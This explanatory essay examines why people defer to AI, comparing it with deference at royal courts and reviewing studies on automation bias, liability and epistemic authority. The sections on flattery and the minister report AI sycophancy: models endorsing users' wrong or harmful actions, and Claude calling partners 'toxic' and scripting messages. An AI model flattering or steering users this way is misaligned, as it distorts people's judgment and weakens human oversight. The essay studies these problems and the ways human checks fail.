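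The teachers deferred to the algorithm even though, as a group, they disapproved of AI grading. They rated it as less able than a colleague, although the difference was smaller when the grade was harsh. On a scale from −5 to +5, their willingness to let AI grade students averaged about −1, and they were slightly more negative about whether it was ethical. The researchers did not test whether the most sceptical teachers resisted more, so the results do not show that an individual's disapproval makes no difference. In work by Beck and colleagues, cited in the same summary, people with more sceptical attitudes to AI caught more of its errors.

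### Rejecting accusations that were probably right

Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, found people making the opposite mistake. They showed 373 people written accounts, some containing lies, of events such as operations and car accidents. Each account came with a verdict from a fictitious AI lie detector, which was right either 54% or 89% of the time, and a confidence level ranging from indecisive to very confident.

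People rightly followed the accurate detector more than the poor one. But they departed further from the detector's verdicts as its confidence rose, especially when the verdict was that someone was lying. Loconte and colleagues had expected people to stay closer to the accurate detector's verdicts when its confidence was high. Human involvement either made the results worse or made no difference.

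Some of this may come from how the experiment measured disagreement. It recorded confidence on a numerical scale, and a verdict near one end leaves people more room to move away from it. But that would not explain why they resisted accusations in particular.

Rejecting the detector was a poor choice because people are very bad at spotting lies. Loconte and colleagues cite reviews in which ordinary people did no better than chance and police officers did little better. They also describe a 2021 experiment by Kleinberg and Verschuere in which an algorithm detected lies with 69% accuracy, but accuracy fell to about chance when people could adjust or overrule it.

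Participants tended to overestimate their ability to detect lies, which partly explains the result. Loconte and colleagues also suggest that people assume others are honest by default, and that calling someone a liar has negative social consequences. The Greek teachers were also judging people, but they were less inclined to correct an AI that was too severe. Perhaps taking three points off an essay feels less like an accusation, but no experiment has compared the two tasks directly. The two results show that people do not consistently accept or consistently resist an AI's harsh verdicts.

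People may also be more likely to follow an AI when they have chosen to consult it. In a 2024 experiment by von Schenk and colleagues, which Loconte and colleagues also describe, people who had asked to see a lie detector's predictions were more likely to follow predictions of lying than people who had no choice about seeing them. Those who asked were presumably already inclined to believe the predictions.

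### Payment, feedback and warnings

If people follow wrong answers because they don't bother to think, paying them to be right should help. Marcoccia and colleagues offered some participants 10 cents for each right answer, took away 10 cents for each wrong one, and paid nothing for "I don't know". Under these rules, it makes sense to answer only when one is more likely to be right than wrong. The researchers reminded 843 people of the rules at every question and got the following results.

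| Group | "I don't know" | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| AI, no payment | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| No AI, payment | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI, payment | 8% | 16% | 76% |

Payment helped people who had AI. They asked for its advice less often (4.5 times in six questions, compared with 5.3 without payment), admitted ignorance more often and got more answers right. But they were still right much less often than people without AI. Under the payment rule, the paid group with AI lost an average of 6 cents a question, a worse result than if they had left every question blank, while the paid group without AI lost about half a cent.

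The same thing happened when the AI's answer appeared automatically. Payment raised the share of right answers from 7% to 14%, while people without AI got 27% right whether or not they were paid. Payment therefore seems to have made people with AI more willing to use what they already knew instead of deferring to it. The sums were small, although the 60 cents at stake was more than the basic fee of 30 pence. Nobody knows whether a larger sum or a risk to their reputation would have closed the rest of the gap.

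Shaw and Nave combined payment with feedback, telling participants after each question whether they had been right. Scores rose, and participants gained even more from the chatbot when it was correct, but it still lowered their scores when it was wrong. The conditions favored feedback because participants got the answers immediately, whereas a loan officer who turns down a creditworthy applicant may never learn of the mistake.

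In July 2026, Vinas and colleagues reported that 223 physicians had failed to learn from data that contradicted an AI system. If that is typical, showing professionals a system's track record will not by itself stop them from following its mistakes.

A simpler remedy is to warn people that the AI can be wrong. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, had people classify images of tissue samples for an invented disease, with help from an AI that kept making the same kind of mistake. Telling them that the AI was wrong 20% of the time made them less likely to follow its errors than telling them that it was right 80% of the time, though the two statements mean the same thing. A general warning about errors and bias also made people less likely to keep making the AI's mistake when they later classified images alone.

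In their third experiment, Vicente and Matute added a group who worked without AI. The warning offered some protection to people who had the faulty AI, but they still made more errors than the group without AI.

Warnings can also make people reject good advice. *The harsh verdict gets a pass* describes a trial by Puppart and Aru in which students took a short course on the weaknesses of AI. Afterwards they followed the AI's wrong recommendations about as often as before, but they ignored more of the correct ones. The more often an AI system is right, the more good advice people will reject out of general suspicion.

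## Do awe, fear and flattery work between people and AI as they did at court?

The right remedy depends on which of the courtiers' motives also lead people to defer to AI. A warning about errors would do little for someone who follows an AI system out of fear, and someone who is simply in awe of it might not take the warning in.

### Awe

Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, found that people who know less about AI are keener to use it. In four polls, though, 64% to 74% of respondents predicted that knowing more about AI would make people want to use it more. All 36 executives the researchers asked at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at customers who knew more about AI.

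Most of the studies used factual questions to measure what people knew. Students with lower scores were more willing to use AI for their assignments, and in another study low scorers reported using AI more over the previous six months.

The low scorers rated AI as less capable and less ethical than the high scorers did, and they feared it more. They were attracted to it because it seemed magical, which gave them a feeling of awe. Someone who knows little about AI may assume that a program able to predict how funny a joke is must have a sense of humour. The program seems less magical to someone who knows enough to see how pattern-matching would produce the prediction. La Boétie explained the awe of the Assyrian kings' subjects in much the same way.

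Awe is a poor explanation for deference in technical work. In their last experiment, Tully and colleagues varied whether the tasks seemed to need human qualities. When the tasks didn't, the pattern reversed, and the people who knew more about AI were keener to use it. So awe probably wasn't why the specialists let a coding agent choose their statistical methods. The studies also measured willingness to use AI, which is different from believing it over oneself, since a person who loves a chatbot's poems can still ignore its medical advice.

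Explaining a trick may reduce awe, but Lack and colleagues argue that people can be more impressed by an AI system that shows its reasoning. Many AI models write out intermediate steps before they answer, a technique called chain of thought, and users often see a summary of these steps or a label such as "analysing". The display looks like someone thinking, though it may not match the process that produced the answer.

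An apparent thinker wins deference only if it also seems superior. People think too, but nobody would ask most of them to calculate a drug dose. AI seems superior partly because of the old belief that machines are precise and objective. It has both a calculator's reputation for precision and a colleague's appearance of thought, while each of them has only one.

Lack and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians saw explanations that contradicted known medical facts. Some concluded that "the model must know something I don't", much as a courtier might decide that the king must have his reasons.

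The paper is a conceptual argument and does not compare people who see an AI system's reasoning with people who don't. There is a decent case for showing the reasoning, since a reader who knows the subject can spot a bad step. The paper cites research on skin diagnosis which suggests that expertise matters a great deal. When AI explained its advice, laypeople became more prone to automation bias, while experienced doctors were better at resisting wrong advice.

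Some users treat an AI system as an authority whose judgment stands above their own. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, call this authority projection. They used AI models to rate 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Claude during one week in December 2025 for this and other patterns. In mild cases, the user sometimes called the AI the expert on a subject. In severe cases, the user treated it as a "sovereign or divine authority". Some of these users addressed the AI as "Master" and asked its permission for routine decisions.

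Anthropic puts the rate of severe cases at about 1 in 3,900 conversations. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 26,000 severe cases daily. Sincere worship must be rarer, because the severe cases included role-play and some consisted of little more than a comment such as "Problem solved, my master" in computer code. When the researchers sorted 539 flagged conversations by the role the user gave the AI, the most common role was an expert or mentor. The next largest group was conversations the classifier had flagged by mistake, in which the user was making the AI call the user "Master".

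Moderate cases were rarer than severe ones, at about 1 in 8,500. This suggests that many of the severe cases may have been a separate practice, such as a game, rather than the result of users sliding gradually from respect into reverence.

In another way, the figure is too low, because it counts only people who declare their submission. The analysts who adopted their agents' methods usually didn't mention the agent afterwards. Measuring deference by authority projection is a bit like measuring obedience at court by counting bows, which would miss courtiers who obeyed without bowing.

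Among conversations that already looked risky, those in which the user treated the AI as an authority more often showed signs that the user had acted on a false belief, or on a script they came to regret. This is only a correlation, and people in distress may be more likely both to submit and to act rashly.

### Fear

When people defer to AI out of fear, they are mostly afraid of other people. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026), an article in the medical journal The BMJ, describes a specialist who examines a lump in a patient's thyroid with ultrasound. The specialist judges it a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious.

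If the specialist wrongly accepts the AI's verdict, the patient bears most of the consequences and may undergo unnecessary and possibly harmful treatment. A specialist who overrides the AI has to reassure the patient, and document and justify the decision not to take a biopsy. If the AI turns out to be right, the patient suffers from the delay and the specialist may be liable for it.

Doctors have some reason to worry about how a jury would see this. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in hypothetical lawsuits. In one case, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and the researchers varied what the jurors learned about AI.

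| What the jurors learned | Share who sided against the radiologist |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and jurors learned how often its all-clears are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist missed the same bleed every time. Jurors were about a third more likely to vote against the radiologist when an AI system had caught the bleed than when nobody mentioned AI. They were slightly less likely to do so when the AI had also missed it than when the radiologist worked without AI.

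Michael Bernstein, who led the study, suspects that people think AI is "magic" and gets everything right. If so, the jurors' awe causes the radiologist's fear. A doctor with no illusions about the software may still have to worry about people who do have them. Many courtiers must have been in the same position, unimpressed by the king but surrounded by his admirers.

A follow-up experiment suggests that jurors don't object to disagreement with AI as such. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* gave 282 people a similar case, in which an AI system correctly flagged a brain scan but the radiologist saw no bleeding. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it, and in the other, the radiologist read it alone first and then again with the AI's result. Penn State, where one of the researchers works, reported in March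 2026 that nearly 75% of jurors found against the radiologist who had read the scan once, compared with 53% for the one who had read it twice.

Both radiologists wrongly disagreed with the AI. The second may have seemed more careful, or seemed to have formed their own opinion, but the experiment did not test these explanations. The mock trials also lacked the expert witnesses and jury deliberation of a real trial. They covered only missed diagnoses, so they don't show how jurors would treat a doctor who followed the AI's false alarm and harmed a healthy patient.

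Fear of a jury differs from fear of a king because jurors punish mistakes. A doctor who overrules an AI system and is right has nothing to answer for in court. Under Tiberius, by contrast, accusers punished people for their remarks, and accurate criticism was especially dangerous.

A doctor who disagrees with an AI system doesn't know in advance which of them is right. Suppose the system is right in nine out of ten of their disagreements. If the doctor overrules it every time, nine out of ten of those decisions will be mistakes, and some will harm patients. As AI systems improve, overruling them becomes legally riskier, even though nobody has become less tolerant of dissent.

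### Flattery

People have little reason to flatter an AI system, which has no offices or estates to give away. Most of the flattery goes from the AI to the user. Researchers call this sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or praise its user at the expense of accuracy.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often AI systems endorsed what people had done or planned to do. On average, 11 models did so 49% more often than humans. This kind of sycophancy is easy to miss because an AI can flatter users while contradicting them. For example, if a user writes, "I think I did something wrong," the AI might reply that they did what was right for them.

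Some of the tests used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose 2,000 posts in which the community had condemned the poster, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. The human figure was zero only because the researchers had selected the posts that way. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful or dishonest plans and actions, such as putting a former supervisor's signature on a piece of work.

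The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 people chatted with an AI system about a real quarrel they had had. Those who got a flattering version rated themselves 25% more in the right than those who got a critical one, and were 10% less willing to make amends. The effects were larger when people imagined themselves in someone else's quarrel. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% apologised or admitted fault after criticism, compared with 50% after flattery.

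After Alexander killed Cleitus, Anaxarchus gave him similar comfort. Arrian thought this harmed the king, and these experiments give his view some support.

It is unclear how much of the difference came from flattery, because the comparison group got replies that disapproved of what they had done and there was no neutral group. The criticism may have widened the gap by making people more apologetic than they would have been on their own.

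People rated the flattering replies as better, trusted the AI 6% to 9% more, and were 13% more willing to use it again. They often described the flattering AI as "objective" or "fair", and flattery affected their judgment more when they saw the adviser as objective. An AI with a reputation for neutrality is therefore well suited to the role of Plutarch's sober flatterer.

In one experiment, telling people that advice came from an AI did not protect them from its flattery. Participants read the same replies but believed that either a person or an AI had written them. They trusted the supposed human more, but the flattery affected their judgment about equally in both cases.

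An AI system can become a flatterer without wanting anything, unlike a courtier who flatters to get something. Developers train AI models partly on people's ratings of their replies. If people give higher ratings to replies that agree with them, training makes agreement more common. A king who promoted whoever pleased him would likewise fill his court with flatterers, even if each of them sincerely believed what he said.

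Sharma and colleagues found some evidence of this pressure. Users gave more favorable ratings to conversations that seemed likely to distort their beliefs, values or actions. Even a model trained to score replies for being helpful, honest and harmless sometimes scored the more distorting reply higher.

The 49% figure probably overstates the problem in the newest systems, since Cheng and colleagues tested older ones such as GPT-4o. Anthropic says sycophancy has declined from one generation of models to the next but has not disappeared. The findings about how people respond to flattery should hold for longer than those about which models flatter.

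### The AI as master

When people are in awe of an AI, it resembles the ruler. When they defer out of fear, the ruler seems to be an employer or a court of law, and when the AI flatters the user, the user resembles the ruler. Each of these comparisons has some merit.

*Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) makes the best case for the AI, though it concerns a future superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at almost everything. It uses the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom, in which one person dominates another if they have the power to interfere in the other's choices as they please, even if they never use it. A dog with a kind owner may roam the house freely, but only as long as the owner allows it.

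Sparrow applies this to a superintelligence that people could not stop. However kind it was, people would be subject to its will and would have "a strong incentive to pander to it". Pettit suggests testing freedom by whether people can look one another in the eye without needing to bow and scrape. Sparrow thinks that humans living with such a machine would fail this test.

Sparrow argues that even if a friendly AI asked people what they wanted and then did it, they would be free only if they could resist its power, as citizens can ultimately overthrow a government. Sparrow also doubts that anyone could make a superintelligence incapable of wanting to act against human interests, and points out that permanently fixing its motives could also fix a mistaken idea of what is good for people.

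The argument is persuasive if we accept that nobody could stop the machine. Sparrow admits finding it hard to judge how likely superintelligence is. For now, a person can usually close the chat window. But people can hand over power gradually. Lack and colleagues give the example of a mode in Anthropic's coding tool in which an AI model, by default, replaces a person in routinely approving generated code. An AI system in that position has a little of a ruler's power to allow and forbid, although people can still take that power back.

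A superintelligence might also be worse to live under than a king. Coenus could make Alexander turn back because Alexander needed his soldiers. People would have nothing to bargain with under a machine that did not need them, so Sparrow's comparison with pets fits that future better than a comparison with courtiers.

If people already saw AI as a kind of ruler, those with the most respect for authority might accept it most readily. Milella and Cabitza (2026) tested a similar idea in *Perceiving AI as an Epistemic Authority or Algority*. They use "algority" to mean people's tendency to grant authority to algorithms where they might otherwise rely on human experts.

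In a survey, 610 people in Italy answered six questions about their attitudes to authority, such as whether all children must learn to respect it, and others about how far they trusted automated systems. They then answered nine questions about AI, such as whether they would want it to judge a criminal case, assess their creditworthiness or choose a route.

Respect for authority had a statistically significant link with only one of the nine answers, the one about the criminal case. People with more respect for authority were slightly less inclined to want an AI judge (a correlation of −0.11, where 0 means no link and −1 a perfect inverse one), which is the opposite of what the comparison with courtiers would suggest. With nine questions tested, one result that weak could easily be due to chance. Trust in automation was linked to greater acceptance of AI in six of the nine answers, though these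 correlations were also small, between 0.15 and 0.26.

This fits the view that people defer to AI because they expect it to perform well, and counts against the idea that they transfer their respect for kings, judges or parents to machines. But the evidence is thin. The researchers began with computer science students and recruited others through them, and over 60% of the sample was under 26. They collected the answers between November 2022 and January 2024, when AI systems were much weaker. Participants also stated preferences about imaginary cases and didn't have to decide whether to contradict real advice.

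The result about criminal cases could also mean that people who respect authority respect human judges in particular, and so regard an AI judge as a usurper. In that case, the survey shows that AI has not inherited the old rulers' legitimacy, but it leaves open whether AI could build some of its own.

### The flattered user

The user may be more like the ruler than the AI is. Users begin and end the conversation, they can switch to a rival system, and their ratings influence how future models behave. If the user is the ruler and the AI is the courtier, the mistakes that the courtier leaves unchallenged are the user's.

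Anthropic's account of the Claude conversations supports this view. In the worrying conversations, users asked for verdicts and instructions, with questions such as "am I wrong?", and accepted the answers with little resistance. Anthropic concludes that these users gave up their judgment voluntarily. This resembles La Boétie's argument, but it is also a convenient conclusion for the company that makes the product. But Anthropic also says that it needs to keep reducing sycophancy, and that its safeguards may miss patterns that develop over a long conversation.

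Flattery, however, does not explain why so many analysts in Anthropic's trial dropped a stated preference when their agent disagreed, because a pure flatterer would have found out what the analyst wanted and supplied reasons for it. If the user is the king, he also has surprisingly little control over what is done in his name. Some users sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, regretted it at once, and complained that "it wasn't me".

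### The employer and the company

If a ruler is someone who can punish, employers fit the role best. The thyroid specialist, like the nurse with the sepsis alert, has to justify an override to people, not to software. Milella and Cabitza mention a sketch from the TV comedy *Little Britain USA* in which a hospital clerk offers a child a joint replacement. When the mother objects, the clerk replies, "the computer says no." The phrase caught on as a description of institutions that use a computer's output to avoid defending their decisions. Arguing with the machine is pointless in such institutions because the power belongs to whoever decided that its output was final.

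The companies that make AI have a different sort of power. If a company deliberately chose which methods its agents favoured, instead of having them picked at random as in Anthropic's trial, it could influence thousands of experts without giving any of them an order. Sparrow suspects that writers on friendly AI neglect questions of power partly because some of their funding comes from organisations that already have so much power. Cheng and colleagues write that developers have little commercial reason to reduce sycophancy, since it brings users back.

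Companies can also shape a decision without taking the blame for it, a position a ruler would envy. Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that requiring a clinician to approve an AI system's output shifts responsibility for safety from the developer to the doctor, who is already short of time.

But a company rarely wants the wrong answer that a user accepts. Xerxes' courtiers kept quiet about a plan he cared about, whereas the maker of a thyroid tool gains nothing when a doctor believes a false alarm and would much prefer the tool to be right. People who accept the mistake may not be thinking about the company. The company is most like a ruler when its interests conflict with the user's, as they can over flattery.

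### A minister who flatters and steers

A highly capable AI may be more like a king's minister than a king. A king might be able to dismiss his minister at any time but still rely on him for information, advice and the wording of letters. The minister would keep his place by being useful and agreeable, and over the years more and more of the king's orders would be the minister's ideas.

In many of the conversations that Sharma and colleagues describe, Claude both flattered users and steered them. Some users asked about a partner's behaviour, and Claude told them that their feelings were valid, called the partner "toxic" or "manipulative", and advised them to leave. It gave other users romantic messages to send word for word and told them how many hours to wait first. These cases were uncommon overall, but about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate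 potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions.

Experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest how flattery could make people defer more to AI. Flattery made people trust the AI more and want to return to it, and people generally give more weight to advice from a source they trust. But the experiments did not test whether flattered users were more likely to accept a wrong answer about something else, so that link is still a guess.

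The comparison also accounts for the radiologist's fear. Contradicting a favoured minister is dangerous because the king listens to him, even if the minister never threatens anyone. In the malpractice cases, the jury is like the king because it has the power to punish and trusts the AI, its favourite. The radiologist is like a lesser courtier who has disagreed with that favourite. The same person may be flattered as the AI's master when asking about a quarrel at home, but be nervous about contradicting it at work.

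The comparison fails on motive. A minister who steers a king usually wants something, such as money or a war, and a suspicious king can ask what the minister stands to gain. An AI system may steer its user because of its developer's interests or an accident of training, and sometimes there is no interest behind it. The analysts in Anthropic's trial would have learned nothing by asking who gained from their agents' advice, because a coin flip had determined what the agents would argue for.

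## When a system is usually right, is it reasonable not to contradict it?

Most of the experiments on wrong advice used errors that researchers had planted or searched for. Many people now check the work of systems that make fewer mistakes than they do, and these people are harder to criticise for deferring.

A study of medical diagnosis in the journal *Science*, which Microsoft announced in October 2026 in *Building Medical Superintelligence*, compared Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians on the same simulated cases. MAI-DxO starts with a patient's first complaint, then chooses questions and tests until it settles on a diagnosis. The physicians could use reference materials. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*, the system correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 very hard cases, compared with 36.1% for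 the physicians. On 325 emergency cases, it scored 80.3% and they scored 46.8%. The tests it ordered would also have cost a third to a half as much as theirs.

The comparison was a little unfair to doctors. UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* notes that specialists or teams usually handle such cases, whereas these physicians were generalists working alone. But it also reports that GPT-5, a general-purpose OpenAI model, got 78.9% of the hard cases right with only a short prompt, so a doctor who consults an ordinary chatbot may be almost as badly outmatched.

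Suppose one of these physicians disagreed with the system about a hard case. If their mistakes were independent, the system would be right and the physician wrong in about 53 of every 100 such cases, and the reverse would be true in about six. A physician who always kept their own diagnosis would lose nearly nine correct diagnoses for each one gained.

### Replacing one's own reasons

The main philosophical argument for deferring began as a theory of government. Joseph Raz argued that an authority is legitimate if people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by deciding for themselves. In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), Linda Zagzebski applied this idea to belief, using a notion of authority broad enough to include even a thermometer. She held that a person should adopt an authority's belief if they conscientiously judge that doing so is more likely to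 give them a belief that survives their own reflection than working it out alone.

Raz and Zagzebski both hold that an authority's verdict should replace one's own reasons, not be weighed with them, a view philosophers call preemption. One argument for it, which Lange calls the track-record argument, is that if a source is reliably better than you, you will be right most often by always agreeing with it. Suppose you have to guess the colour of a light that is randomly red 80% of the time. If you always guess red, you will be right 80% of the time, but if you guess red only 80% of the time, to allow for the exceptions, you will be right 68% of the time. Similarly, disagreeing with the source helps only if you can tell when it is likely to be wrong.

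In *Humans Out of the Loop*, Himmelreich (2026) argues that people mistake hard cases for easy ones, so they ignore AI advice when it would help them most. People who recognise this weakness should, in Himmelreich's view, commit in advance to following the AI, much as Odysseus had himself tied to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Himmelreich adds that third parties may make this commitment for people who won't make it themselves, and that in some situations nobody should review the AI's decisions.

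There is some good evidence that it is reasonable to defer to a system that is usually right. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed over 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When people's first answer conflicted with a correct AI, they switched only 34% of the time. When the AI was wrong and they were right, they kept their answer 80% of the time. By these averages, they would have got three or four more cases in every hundred right if they had always accepted the AI's answer.

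The people who accepted nearly any answer about film details behaved differently, perhaps because many of them had no answer of their own to defend. But Himmelreich's argument depends only on people being bad at telling good advice from bad, and someone who accepts all advice is no better at this than someone who rejects it all.

Odysseus had an advantage over anyone who binds themselves to an AI, because he knew what the danger was and when it would end. A commitment to follow an AI system also needs a rule for ending it, in case the system or its users change. Himmelreich would let third parties impose the commitment, which is uncomfortable because it is roughly what the nurse Melissa Beebe said her hospital had done with its sepsis alerts. But the alert's mistake about her patient doesn't prove that the policy was bad, since a policy can save lives overall and still be wrong in individual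 cases.

Some philosophers doubt that a theory of political authority can justify deferring to others about what to believe. Jäger (2015), in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding*, calls preemption a "Hobbesian approach", after Thomas Hobbes, who wanted subjects to give up much of their own judgment to a sovereign. Keren (2014), in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, accepts preemption but thinks Raz's justification for it fails for belief because political and epistemic authorities differ too much.

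A ruler can sometimes make an action right by ordering it. If the king tells the army to gather on Tuesday, then Tuesday is the right day, even if Wednesday would have done just as well. But a diagnosis doesn't change whether a tumour is harmless, whoever makes it. Some deference at court made sense because armies need to coordinate, but that isn't a reason to believe an AI system's diagnosis.

### Weighing the AI's verdict with other evidence

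Lange rejects preemption for AI and defends the total evidence view, in which people should weigh an authority's verdict as one strong reason alongside their own. Lange worries that people may assume a successful AI system has already taken their reasons into account, and that a doctor who replaces their own reasoning with an unexplained output has nothing to support the conclusion. The second worry applies more to scoring software than to current language models, which readily give reasons.

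In Lange's version, users defer to a system of proven reliability unless one of four conditions holds:

1. The question lies outside the field in which the system has proved reliable.
2. There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
3. A comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
4. The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

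The loan officer met the second condition by knowing of a flaw in the data. An ordinary reviewer who merely disagrees with a much better system doesn't meet the third.

The fourth condition is the easiest to abuse. A doctor can nearly always think of something about a patient that a system might have missed, and if Himmelreich is right, the doctor's sense of when the omission matters is unreliable. Lange suggests giving the AI the missing reason and asking it to reassess. This is a sensible test, but a sycophantic AI may change its answer just to agree with the user.

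With so few exceptions, the total evidence view starts to look like preemption. Hexsel's *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior* also narrows the gap by defending a restricted form of preemption, which lets people disagree with an authority in a limited range of cases. The two views may still leave a person who follows the AI with different levels of confidence, which matters if someone else could take a second look.

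Lange thought in 2025 that few AI systems would meet the standard for this kind of deference, partly because of their accuracy, which has since improved a great deal. But Lange also requires continuing checks on reliability and some way for users to notice when an exception applies, and a more accurate system does not necessarily have either.

### Ten thousand cases

Suppose an AI system and a human reviewer each judge 10,000 yes-or-no cases, such as whether a scan shows a fracture. The AI is right 99% of the time and the reviewer 90%. Their errors are independent, so the reviewer is right just as often on the cases the AI gets wrong as on the rest.

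| | Reviewer right | Reviewer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 8,910 | 990 |
| AI wrong | 90 | 10 |

The AI and the reviewer disagree on 1,080 cases, and the AI is right in 990 of them, or 91.7%. If the reviewer overruled it every time they disagreed, they would correct 90 errors and introduce 990, raising the total from 100 to 1,000.

But those 1,080 cases contain 90 of the AI's 100 errors. The AI is wrong in about one in 12 cases where the two disagree, compared with about one in 900 where they agree. So a reviewer who disagrees with the AI should usually expect to be wrong, but their disagreement is an excellent guide to which cases someone should check again.

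A reviewer who practised preemption would be 99% confident in the AI's answer whether or not they had disagreed with it. A reviewer who weighed both judgments would be 91.7% confident after a disagreement and 99.9% confident after an agreement. Both would follow the AI, but only the second would have a reason to recheck disagreements in particular. This is a good argument for the total evidence view, though a defender of preemption could reply that people can believe the AI and still report that they would have answered differently.

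How much the reviewer's doubt is worth depends on who looks at the case next.

| What happens to the 1,080 disagreements | Errors left in 10,000 cases |
|---|---|
| The AI's answer stands | 100 |
| The reviewer overrules the AI | 1,000 |
| A second reviewer, also right 90% of the time, decides | 118 |
| A check that is right 95% of the time decides | 64 |
| A perfect check decides | 10 |

The second reviewer makes the results slightly worse, because they get 972 of the 1,080 cases right and the AI gets 990. The next check is worth having only if it is right more than 91.7% of the time on these cases. It might be a senior specialist, a laboratory test or more time.

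Several ordinary reviewers can also do the job together. If a second reviewer looks at the disputed cases without knowing what the first one thought, the two will agree against the AI in 180 cases, and the AI will still be right in 99 of them. If a third reviewer looks at those 180, all three will agree against the AI in about 83 cases, and they will be right in about 73. Overruling the AI only in those 83 cases cuts its errors from 100 to 37 and takes 1,260 extra readings. This works only if the first reviewer reports disagreements despite probably being wrong.

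Courtiers could only voice doubts, since the king made the decision. By contrast, a reviewer whose screen offers only "accept" and "reject" can overrule the AI, which is usually a mistake, but can't ask for a better check.

### When people and AI make the same mistakes

The errors are probably not independent. A blurred scan is hard for people and AI systems alike, and an AI system that learned from human judgments may have learned human mistakes.

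Suppose the reviewer is still right 90% of the time overall but spots only half of the AI's 100 errors. The reviewer now disagrees with the AI on 1,000 cases, and the AI is right in 950 of them. The next check of these disagreements must be right more than 95% of the time to help. Even a perfect check leaves 50 errors, because the reviewer agreed with the AI's wrong answers in those cases and they were never checked again.

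Berger and colleagues found many shared errors. They tested a procedure in which a person and an AI system judge a case separately, and a second person decides the case when the two disagree. The second person backed the AI 71% of the time when it was right, but rejected it only 47% of the time when it was wrong. If the errors had been independent, the second person would have been equally accurate in both situations.

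The procedure still beat giving people AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. It needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, and Berger and colleagues suggest saving senior experts for this role. But the AI systems in these datasets were right only 77% of the time. In their mathematical model, once an AI system is much more accurate than the people, accepting its advice almost indiscriminately can beat asking a second person to decide.

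### Why people stop checking

The reviewer in the example has to judge all 10,000 cases to discover the 1,080 disagreements. That is a lot of work to find 90 errors. Checking a case is worthwhile only if

error rate × detection rate × loss > cost of checking

where the detection rate is the chance that the check catches an error, and the loss is the harm an uncaught error would do. Suppose a check costs $9 and catches 90% of errors. If the AI is wrong once in 100 cases, the check pays for itself when an error would cost more than $1,000. If the AI is wrong once in 1,000 cases, an error would have to cost more than $10,000. A tenfold fall in errors raises the loss needed tenfold.

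As the AI becomes more accurate, the reviewer also raises more false alarms for each error they find. In the example, the ratio is 11 to 1. With an AI that is right 99.9% of the time, it would be 111 to 1, and colleagues would soon tire of the reviewer's objections.

People can therefore have good reasons to stop checking. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) shows that it can be rational to follow an AI system even when it is less accurate than oneself, if the small gain in accuracy from thinking for oneself isn't worth the effort. But people decide this based on the error rate they believe the system has, and they may be mistaken about it. Stein describes "learned carelessness", in which people learn from a run of good results that they don't need to check.

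The reviewer also spends time and attention on the check but, like the thyroid specialist, rarely suffers most of the harm from a missed error. So reviewers will tend to stop checking while it is still worthwhile for everyone else.

An employer could try to fix this by paying for accuracy. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, show why this gets expensive. In their model, the AI is wrong with probability p, and a worker who makes effort e catches an error with probability q(e). The worker's output is then right with probability 1 − p(1 − q(e)). If each right answer earns a reward R, the worker increases their effort until the extra reward equals the extra cost of effort:

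R × p × q′(e) = c′(e)

Here q′(e) is how much a little more effort raises the chance of catching an error, and c′(e) is what that effort costs the worker. If p falls to a tenth of its value, R must rise tenfold to keep the worker equally careful. Yin and colleagues prove that when pay depends only on accuracy, cleverer payment rules can slow this growth but can't stop it. Their result extends work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who called the problem the human-AI contracting paradox.

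Yin and colleagues propose planting errors in a small share of tasks and paying workers a bonus for catching them. A worker's effort then depends on how often the employer plants errors and how large the bonus is, however rarely the AI itself fails. The planted errors have to look like real ones, or workers will learn to recognize them and approve the rest without checking.

Bastani and Cachon's work also suggests preferring AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. People could then save their attention for the weak ones. An AI system that fails on one in 1,000 scans without any pattern is much harder to supervise than one that fails equally often but only on scans of children.

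### Would a worse AI be better?

If reliable AI makes people careless, an organisation might do better with less reliable AI. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) examines this in a model where a worker and an AI system both search for the best project. The AI finds it with probability E, while the worker's chance of learning about the projects depends on their effort.

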